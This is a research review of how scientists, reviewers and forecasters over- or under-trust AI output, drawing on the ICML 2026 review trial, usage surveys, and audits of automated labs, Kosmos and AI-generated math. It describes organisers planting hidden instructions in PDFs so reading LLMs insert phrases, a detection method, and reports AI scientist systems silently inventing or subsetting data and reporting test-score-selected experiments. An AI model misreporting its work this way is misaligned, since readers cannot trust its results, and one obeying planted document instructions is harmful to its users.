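Letting reviewers use LLMs made almost no difference to which papers a large conference accepted. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submissions, to compare two reviewing policies. One banned reviewers from using LLMs, while the other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

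The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. When reviewers could use LLMs, their reviews were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the process rated those reviews slightly higher. The extra length may explain about half of the difference in ratings.

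In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned the policies to reviewers who were willing to accept either one. When reviewers from both groups read the same paper, their scores differed by only 0.002 points on average, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 points in either direction.

These results describe the effect of a policy, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the other policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 48% of sampled reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the other policy. If the policy changed only 13% of reviews, the difference between those two figures, an LLM could have moved each of their scores by about half a point without the experiment clearly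 detecting it. The survey suggests a larger difference of 69 percentage points, because 91.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM when they were allowed to, compared with 22.5% under the ban. If the policy changed that many reviews, the effect on each score was probably no more than about 0.1 points.

Average scores can also hide reliance errors. If an LLM misleads one reviewer into praising a weak paper and another into criticising a strong one, the average stays the same. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the reviews were accurate. They cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Reviewers who refuse all help from an LLM may therefore miss errors too.

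#### Phrases planted in the reviews

The ICML organisers did plant phrases in the LLMs' output, but they did so to enforce the ban. They hid instructions in the papers' PDFs telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. Both phrases appeared in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and in about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the other policy.

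In these well over 1,000 reviews, the reviewers submitted an LLM's text with the planted phrases still in it. This is some of the most direct evidence that researchers copy AI output without checking it closely. But the phrases were not false claims about the paper, and a careful reader might have seen no reason to remove them. Nobody knows how many other reviewers gave a paper to an LLM and then deleted or rewrote the phrases, so these percentages are not rates of automation bias.

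### The experiment that is still missing

One widely reported trial of how scientists handle AI predictions cannot serve as evidence, because MIT has disavowed the paper describing it. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, released the paper in late 2024. According to the paper, a randomised introduction of AI to 1,018 scientists in a company's materials laboratory raised the number of new materials they discovered by 44%, and the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Articles published before then may cite the results as fact.

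None of the other experiments answers the question that this paper claimed to settle. Brodeur and colleagues gave researchers a realistic task but did not control what ChatGPT told them. Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would study, which may differ from what they would spend money on. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out real projects but assigned them the ideas. The research still lacks an experiment in which scientists receive predictions that the experimenters know to be right or wrong, and then choose which experiments to run.

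Such a trial could use compounds that a laboratory has tested without publishing the results. Chemists with a limited budget would choose which compounds to buy and test. Some would see no predictions, and others would see a mixture of right and wrong ones. If chemists who saw a wrong prediction chose a useless compound more often than those who saw none, the difference would measure the harm from following the prediction. To also test for algorithm aversion, the experimenters could tell some chemists that the predictions came from an AI and others that the same predictions came from a colleague.

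The trial would not have to be very large. If chemists chose a useless compound 30% of the time without a prediction and 45% of the time with a wrong one, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 160 choices in each group, or 20 chemists making eight each. The trial would need more choices if some chemists were consistently more trusting than others. The experimenters would also have to measure the time and expense of checking, to tell bias from a reasonable decision not to check.

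A planned experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, would record everything reviewers ask an LLM and everything it answers, and would vary how much guidance reviewers get on using it. These records could show whether a reviewer repeated a particular wrong statement from the LLM, which the ICML study could not. But the experiment would still concern judgments of finished papers, where a reviewer's mistake does not use up a laboratory's budget or determine what data the laboratory collects next.

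## Surveys and usage records of scientists

Surveys and usage records show how scientists use AI in their own projects, where they choose the questions and the results have consequences for them. Experimenters usually set the task, so they can't see which tasks scientists would give to AI or how they would use the time it saves. But usage records seldom include the right answers, so researchers can rarely use them to count how often scientists follow wrong output or reject right output.

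OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell the tools they studied, each published a large study of scientists' AI use between September and November 2026. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude.

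### Who proposes the research question

An OpenAI study covers 580,186 scientific messages from about a month of use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Only 0.4% asked the AI to carry out research from start to finish.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study by 智东西, reports that 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages during the month to explore or refine a research idea. Scientists supplied a specific question in about 35% of such messages, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in about 36%, and asked it to propose the question in about 23%. The remaining 6% fit none of these groups.

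Scientists therefore brought the question or the idea in about seven out of ten of these messages. This share may understate ChatGPT's influence on what they study. Suppose a scientist asks for five possible projects, picks one and sends nine more messages to refine it. ChatGPT proposed the project, but only one message in ten asked for a proposal. Liao and colleagues also found that scientists often asked for proposals when exploring research directions, and usually supplied the question themselves once they had a specific one to develop. A missing hypothesis would do the most damage early on, when scientists are choosing a direction.

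Asking an AI for proposals is not a mistake in itself, because a scientist may read the suggestions and discard them all. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, an article in the Chinese science press (许, 2026), Liao told reporters that an important open question is how many of the AI's ideas end up in published papers.

### How often scientists follow up on an answer

On average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests. Liao and colleagues counted a follow-up when the scientist's next message on a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. This measure includes some messages that are not checks and misses many checks, so it does not show that scientists accepted the other two-thirds of answers unchecked.

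| What the scientist does next | Counted as a follow-up? | Has the scientist checked the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph | Yes | No |
| Asks ChatGPT whether its answer is right | Yes | Only with the same model |
| Runs the code and compares the output with a known result | No | Yes |
| Opens the paper that ChatGPT cited | No | Yes |
| Pastes the answer into a manuscript unread | No | No |

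The rates for different tasks suggest that many follow-ups are revisions. Writing and communication had the highest rate (38%), compared with 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. People often reword a text several times without doubting its content.

Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater scientific expertise. They should do this if the AI makes more errors on such requests, or if errors there do more harm. However, difficult requests may also produce less clear or less complete answers, and scientists would then ask for more changes even if they did not suspect an error.

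To protect privacy, the researchers sorted the messages with an automatic classifier and did not read them. Critics quoted by 许 object that nobody could check the classification by hand. As in any research that treats a model's labels as measurements, labelling errors could distort the results. If the classifier recognised 80% of real follow-ups and wrongly labelled 10% of other messages as follow-ups, a measured rate of 31.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%. If it wrongly labelled 20% of other messages, the true rate would be about 20%.

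The participants had also applied to join the programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. In the experiments on faces and on greenhouse gas figures, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at noticing its errors. If scientists are similar, those in the programme may check AI results less than their colleagues do. But regular users may have learned where ChatGPT tends to fail, which would make their checks more effective.

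### Time saved and time spent checking

OpenAI also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The estimate was highest for research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35 times.

On these estimates, a task that takes an hour with AI would take 1 hour and 54 minutes without it, so the scientist could spend up to 54 more minutes checking the result before AI stopped saving time. The limit would be 110 minutes for software and 21 minutes for administration. If the estimates are right, most scientists could check more than they do now and still save time.

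Yet when asked about difficulties with the programme, participants most often named the time needed to check and correct ChatGPT's output (45.4%). The answer shows that these scientists know they should check, and many of them must be doing it, but it doesn't show that they check enough. A scientist who verifies every reference and one who has given up verifying because it takes too long could both give this answer.

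In Google's survey, scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week on average with AI, most of which they put back into research. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes this checking as offsetting some of the time saved.

The saving of seven hours a week may be compatible with the near doubling of speed. If an hour of work with AI replaces 1.9 hours without it, a scientist needs only about eight hours of work with AI a week to save seven. The rest of the week, which might include laboratory work, teaching and meetings, would take as long as before.

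Both figures are scientists' own estimates, and neither study compared them with a group working without AI. 许 reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the OpenAI figures because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gives his doubt some support, because its AI-assisted teams felt they were faster when they were not, though current models may save more time. Scientists who overestimate the time AI saves have a poor basis for deciding how much checking is worthwhile.

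### Untested hypotheses

Nearly half of the 637 US and UK researchers in Google's survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders. Codreanu and colleagues explain that AI speeds up quantitative and computational work, so the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

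Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and its members used to propose 10. If AI helps them propose 15, the backlog grows by 5 a month and reaches 60 after a year. The laboratory can now test only two-thirds of its ideas, so somebody has to decide which to leave out.

Scientists who describe an AI-generated hypothesis as untested have not mistaken a prediction for a result, so a backlog of such hypotheses is not a sign that they trust AI too much. But a backlog makes errors of judgment more harmful, because testing a false lead takes the place of testing another hypothesis. The study by Si and colleagues suggests that scientists are not good at choosing which hypotheses to test from written proposals. A laboratory could also ask an AI to rank the hypotheses, but its members would then be relying on AI both for the ideas and for the decision about which to test.

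Participants in the OpenAI survey could choose up to three constraints on their research. Difficulty in validating or reproducing results was chosen by 25.5%, a shortage of time or staff by 51.8%, and a shortage of funding by 43.8%. Those shortages also limit how many hypotheses a laboratory can test.

### Safer questions and narrower topics

Scientists also told Google's researchers that their work had shifted towards safer questions. This fits the finding by Bao and colleagues that scientists prefer AI hypotheses that seem likely to be true. Scientists in Google's survey also said that AI gave them more insights from other fields. Both can be true, since a biologist might borrow a statistical method from physics to study a question with a fairly predictable answer.

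The researchers extracted 367 reasons from OpenAI's participants' written answers about why AI would speed up discovery. Of these, 52% were about finishing tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions. These are expectations, whereas the scientists in Google's survey described a change they had already noticed.

Researchers can look for such changes across whole fields by studying published papers. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Hao and colleagues linked the use of AI to a narrower range of research topics. Commenting on the OpenAI study, Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, similarly warned that scientists who get their ideas from AI may crowd into the same popular topics.

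A field's research can narrow even if nobody trusts AI too much. Anthropic's study found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Suppose a field publishes 50 papers a year on topics with plenty of data and 50 on others. If AI doubles output on the first group and does nothing for the second, the first group's share rises from 50% to 67%, even though no scientist has abandoned a topic or accepted a wrong answer.

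There are other explanations that don't involve over-trust. Scientists who take up AI may have already worked on crowded topics, and funders may favour projects that use it. In Gans's model, a moderately capable AI leads even perfectly informed scientists to choose less novel projects. To attribute the effect to over-trust, researchers would have to show that scientists dropped good questions because they believed an AI's mistaken judgment of those questions, and publication records don't include questions that nobody pursued. Bao and colleagues' analysis of 39 million papers has the same weakness.

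Anthropic's finding can also be read more favourably. People who use a tool mainly where it works well have a good general sense of its abilities, which is part of what Lee and See mean by well-placed trust. They may still miss individual errors in the tasks they hand over. If current models could help with the hardest problems, not using them for those problems would be under-reliance.

### What scientists insist on checking themselves

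Usage records show what people ask an AI but not why they accept or refuse its help. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out research tasks with some independence. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, several interviewees described checking answers against the original publications instead of trusting a summary. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

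That second worry is about an omission error, which opening the cited papers does not reveal. A summary can represent ten supportive studies accurately and leave out five that contradict them. To notice the omission, the scientist has to search independently, which takes much of the effort the AI was supposed to save. Ai2 therefore suggests testing whether literature-review tools overlook contradictory evidence. It also notes that scientists may need to know whether an agent followed the requested method and which files it opened.

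Ai2 sorted the interviewees' concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only some of these are about whether an answer is right. A scientist may reject an accurate agent because it would have access to confidential patient data, or because nobody could explain its method to a reviewer. An experimenter who recorded only whether people accepted correct advice would count this rejection as under-reliance. But it isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because the scientist may reasonably value a human colleague's ability to explain a method and take responsibility for it.

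Some interviewees also limited their use of AI to protect their own skills. An early-career biologist used it less while learning techniques they hoped to teach one day. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. Both accepted slower work to build the expertise they would later need to check an AI's work.

These 17 people came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, and their answers are self-reported. Stated trust can also differ from actual use, as it did in Skitka's flight simulation. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes climate scientists who wrote a report with an AI assistant and then answered a survey. None of them trusted the AI fully, 69% trusted it partly and 31% did not trust it at all, yet all of them said it had made the work at least twice as fast. The percentages fit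 a group of only 13, which would mean that four people did not trust the AI at all but still found it very useful.

The climate scientists revised the assistant's draft heavily, adding most of the final report's content and most of its references. When asked whether the draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. The paper treats this as reassuring because fewer than half were concerned, but people can't easily judge whether they were anchored, since they would have to imagine the report they would have written without the draft. A draft can determine which topics a report covers even if experts rewrite every paragraph.

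Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so none can show whether scientists' trust is rising or falling. A rise in trust would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect either complacency or better models, as could the radiologists' growing acceptance of AI alerts.

### Telling readers about AI use

Reviewers and readers can still check AI output that the scientist did not, but they are less likely to do so if they don't know that AI was involved. Nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to an Oxford University Press survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, said of the OpenAI study that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few declare it.

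Some undeclared AI use, such as correcting grammar, is harmless. It matters more when an AI labelled the data or chose the analysis. If reviewers assume that people labelled 10,000 documents when an LLM did, they have no reason to ask how its labels compare with a sample labelled by hand.

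## Cases of AI-generated results that scientists accepted, doubted or rejected

Surveys rarely record whether the AI's output was right. But other people have since checked a few AI-generated results, so we can assess whether accepting or rejecting them was a mistake.

Such cases can show that a kind of error happens, how people found it and what information they needed, but not how often it happens, because people write about strikingly wrong or right results, not routine predictions that a scientist checked and forgot. Cases also seldom reveal what the scientists were thinking. A scientist who publishes a false result may have trusted a machine too much, but may also have been in a hurry or chosen the wrong test.

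### New materials from an automated laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the products scatter X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks. An algorithm compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target compound to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it had not. The group reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help.

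Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they judged that the A-Lab had misidentified the large majority and that the rest were already known. They praised other parts of the work, including the robots and the AI's choice of recipes.

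Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. For example, a calculation might predict a crystal in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. In a real sample, the two elements may share those positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered material for decades. Iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally, so the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered materials can be nearly impossible to tell apart.

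The A-Lab's test for novelty could not reliably catch this mistake. It counted a compound as new if one database listed it as a prediction and a database of known crystals did not include it. The first database contains no disordered compounds, and the second lacks many of them.

Leeman and colleagues also criticise the A-Lab paper for looking only for confirmation. A good match between the measured pattern and the target's pattern is weak evidence if a mixture of known compounds would match equally well, so chemists should test that possibility too. A false success would also end the search for that compound, because the A-Lab changed its recipe only after a failure.

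In a 2026 *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper, published in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues say that readers had misinterpreted the claim of novelty, and that it meant only that the materials were new to the prediction platform. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the result.

| | A-Lab paper, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Correction, 2026 |
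|---|---|---|---|
| Were the materials new? | Yes | No, none of the 43 | Not necessarily new to science |
| Had the A-Lab made its targets? | Yes, 41 of 58 | Mostly not | Yes for 36 of 40, with 4 inconclusive |

The correction removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 confirmed successes out of 57 targets, or 63% instead of 71%. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

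Both sides therefore now accept that the A-Lab did not discover dozens of materials unknown to science. They still disagree about what it made. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, because a chemist could describe a disordered version of a target either as the target or as a different, known compound.

If Leeman and colleagues are right about the identifications, the A-Lab paper contains something close to commission errors, since the team had access to X-ray patterns and records of known compounds that contradicted the algorithm. But the claim of novelty came from a definition that people had chosen, not from an algorithm. The misidentifications don't prove automation bias either, because the team could have made them by accepting the algorithm's identifications without checking them, or by studying every pattern but looking only for a match with the target.

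### Three hypotheses about radiation

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses with little human help. In *When AI Does Science* (November 2025), Nusrat and Nusrat audited three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They doubted its output from the start, treating it as a set of claims to test.

Each hypothesis said that the activity of certain genes predicts some later outcome. A correlation alone is poor evidence for such a claim, because many genes rise and fall together and a randomly chosen group may predict the outcome just as well. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore built a null model, a picture of what chance would produce:

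1. They recomputed the correlation, or other measure of success, for the genes that Kosmos had named.
2. They drew thousands of random genes, or random sets with the same number of genes, from the same data.
3. They computed the same measure for every random draw.
4. They counted the share of random draws that did at least as well as Kosmos's genes. A share below 5% counted as evidence for the claim.

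| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random draws that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells switch on p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
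| Twelve genes predict when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Ranking score of 0.613, where 0.5 is chance | 1.66% |

OGT and CDO1 were part of the same hypothesis, so its result was mixed. Nusrat and Nusrat summarise the audit as one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the twelve genes) and one false result (p53).

The twelve genes ranked patients better than almost all random sets did. However, 37% of random sets produced an estimated increase in risk per point of score at least as large as that of the twelve genes. Many genes are more active in dividing cells, so a set that seems specific to prostate cancer may only measure how fast a tumour grows.

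A researcher who accepted everything Kosmos proposed would have adopted its claims about p53 and OGT, which did no better than chance. The p53 claim would have been hard to reject on sight, because cells do have to detect damage before p53 can respond to it. Rejecting everything would have meant missing CDO1, a gene that specialists don't usually associate with radiation. The audit needed only public data and simple statistics, so it took fewer resources than new experiments would have.

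The audit's verdicts, both for and against claims, are less certain than its summary suggests. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation at least as strong as the one for p53. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8%), so data from four cell lines could hardly have passed the 5% test. The audit therefore shows that Kosmos had no good evidence for the claim, but not that the claim is false.

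The evidence for CDO1 has the opposite weakness. If 0.39% of genes do as well as CDO1, a set of 20,000 genes contains about 78 of them. A system that searched all the genes for a strong correlation would be sure to find one, whether or not it meant anything. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which may have given it better reasons to pick CDO1. But Nusrat and Nusrat tested its claims on the same datasets it had analysed, and acknowledge that new data would be a better test.

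### Flaws that a finished paper hides

Nusrat and Nusrat could rebuild Kosmos's analyses, but someone who reads only a finished paper may not be able to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined the work of two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for hidden flaws. Both systems can carry out a machine-learning project from first idea to written paper. A paper by The AI Scientist v2 had passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

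The systems might have memorised the answers to well-known problems, so Luo and colleagues invented a new one. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data at random. When a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a method trained without seeing them cannot be expected to score above 80%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had looked at them during training.

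Neither system did that, but both sometimes invented their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. When Luo and colleagues asked them to choose 4 of 20 datasets for testing a method, the systems tended to pick those on which earlier methods had done well, or the first few on the list. Their choice of performance measure could also depend on the order of the options in the instructions. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately picked measures that made their results look better.

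The most serious flaw was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both could see the final test scores when choosing, and they favoured experiments with high scores even if the earlier training or validation results were weak. Suppose a system tries ten methods that are each right 70% of the time, tests each on 100 cases and reports only the best score. If the methods' errors are unrelated, that score will be about 77% on average. The paper will then report an improvement of about seven points that does not exist, and readers will see no sign of the error.

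Luo and colleagues then had an LLM judge whether the systems' work contained such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it was given only the paper, and 74% of the time when it was also given the code and the logs of what the system had done. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time if half of the papers were flawed.

These figures describe an LLM auditor, and human reviewers might do better or worse. They still matter when judging a reviewer who accepts a flawed AI-written paper. If the reviewer never saw the nine discarded experiments, accepting the paper was an error but not necessarily automation bias, because the reviewer lacked the information that Hullman and colleagues require before calling a decision biased. The scientist who ran the system could have opened the logs, so their accepting the result is harder to excuse.

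### Tools that researchers accept unchecked

Researchers seldom describe AI output they accepted without checking, but *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) gives some first-hand examples. Since 2024, Marai's group at the University of Illinois Chicago has used bin2cell, a model that outlines cells in images, without looking into whether anyone had validated it. They suggest that they trust it because it meets a need and works reasonably well.

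That is some evidence that the tool works, but it covers only errors people can see. If a model regularly merged small neighbouring cells, the images might look fine even though every cell count was too low. The group reports no harm from bin2cell, and it may have been reasonable not to check it if errors would do little damage to their work.

In 2025 the group also noticed that clinicians trusted a medical AI system's predictions unconditionally, although it knew that some of the predictions were wrong. The system could display similar past patients to help users judge a prediction. People who had helped build it liked this feature, but the wider audience neither used the feature nor saw its value.

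These are recollections, without counts, from an article that argues for more research on over-reliance. Marai and colleagues also had to infer what the clinicians thought. Their account of bin2cell is more informative because it describes their own reasons. They used it because it was convenient and had not visibly failed, and did not cite a belief that the model is superior to a person.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

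On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 372 open mathematical problems, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more by repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The withdrawals are 0.4% of the collection, and Leech and colleagues consider revisions like those 14 normal in research mathematics.

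The withdrawals show how one error can spread when results build on each other. Another manuscript in the collection proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a question that had been open for decades. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mathematician who wants to rely on it has to consider three manuscripts.

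#### How many had computer-checkable proofs

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, puts the share at around 45%. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

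That last fact is weaker evidence for Lean than it may seem, because all three manuscripts failed from a single error, and an error occurring at random would have been in one without Lean code more than half the time. The better reason to trust the Lean proofs is that the computer would normally reject a proof containing this kind of sign error.

A reader can still expect too much of the code. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases, or about one in eight, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. In those cases, a mathematician who saw that the manuscript "comes with Lean" and assumed that the computer had checked the main theorem would be wrong. For example, one manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

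OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on 372. This kind of selection would be a serious flaw in the work of the AI systems that Luo and colleagues tested, because the best of many noisy scores is misleading. Selection does not weaken a proof, because if every step is valid, the theorem is true however many other attempts failed.

Mathematicians' time to check the results is scarce. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who needed a week to check each manuscript without a computer's help would take about 14 years to check the whole collection.

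#### Rejection on other grounds

Some mathematicians rejected the release without disputing its proofs. 金融界 reports that a volunteer association of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power, said mathematicians had not asked for the work, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, reposted the statement.

The association wants mathematics to centre on human understanding. Someone can hold that view while believing every theorem in the collection, so it is not algorithm aversion as researchers define it. It could still lead to under-reliance. If a mathematician worked for a year on a problem that one of the manuscripts had already solved, the year might bring new understanding, but it would be wasted if the aim was only to learn the answer.

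### The four-colour proof of 1976

Fifty years earlier, mathematicians had argued about whether to trust a machine's work. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois used an ordinary computer program, not AI, to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour.

Appel and Haken began by supposing that the four-colour theorem is false, in which case there must be a smallest map that needs five colours. They compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed, largely by hand, that such a map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, so no such map exists.

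Many mathematicians were uneasy about the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem because nobody could check the computer's part by reading it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant relying on something like experimental evidence. Others disliked it because a long list of cases doesn't explain why four colours are enough.

Later proofs confirmed the theorem. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, which also used a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Germany, found the best-known error in the original proof in 1981. It was in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989.

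An earlier human proof of the four-colour theorem offers a rough comparison. The English lawyer and mathematician Alfred Kempe published it in 1879. It was short enough for mathematicians to read, and they accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal gap. About a century after Kempe's paper, some mathematicians doubted a correct computer proof of the theorem because they could not read it in the same way.

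The doubters were not necessarily averse to machines. Robin Wilson's history of the problem, *Four Colors Suffice* (2002), describes a lecture on the proof after which the audience divided by age. Listeners over 40 did not believe that a computer's proof could be correct, while those under 40 did not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations could be. The older listeners may have shown aversion, but the younger ones doubted the hand calculations, which is where Schmidt found an error. Scepticism was also more reasonable in 1976 than it would be today, because mathematicians had no independent proof and little experience of computer-assisted ones.

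### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Weather forecasting is a better test of under-trust because forecasts can be checked within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and its forecasters consult many models before issuing an official forecast. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared those official forecasts with those from Google DeepMind's model. Up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well.

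*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says the centre ranks the model among its best tools, so the forecasters did not reject it. But the official forecasts would probably have been more accurate if forecasters had moved them closer to the model's.

Suppose the position DeepMind's model predicts five days ahead is 140 miles off, the official forecast is 200 miles off and the average of all other models is 220 miles off. If all three miss in the same direction, the forecasters have moved a quarter of the way from the other models' average towards DeepMind's prediction, which means they gave it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 1 would have reduced the official forecast's error by 60 miles.

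Forecasters might give a model a low weight for reasons other than aversion. Lowry's comparison uses hindsight, and forecasters could not know in June which model would be best in September. Part of a season includes few storms, so some of the model's lead may be luck. It can also make sense to change an official forecast gradually, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because the public may stop listening if the predicted landfall jumps from one state to another and back within a day.

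Forecasters have also relied on computer models for decades. If they gave DeepMind's model too little weight, they mostly favoured other algorithms instead, so a general dislike of algorithms is unlikely to be the cause. Caution about a new kind of model with a short record is a more plausible explanation. Researchers could test this by comparing how far forecasters moved towards DeepMind's model with how far they moved towards conventional models that had been equally accurate up to that point.

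## Tests of ways to correct over-trust and under-trust

A remedy for over-trust can help people recognise wrong output, or it can just make them follow all output less, so that they accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones. A remedy for under-trust can likewise make people follow wrong output along with correct output. Experimenters have to measure responses to both correct and wrong output to tell these effects apart.

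Most experiments on remedies have involved students and online participants, and a few have involved pilots or doctors. The practices recommended for research rest mainly on argument, mathematics or reanalysis of data.

### Accountability and training

People who have to answer for their errors have more reason to check an automated aid. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

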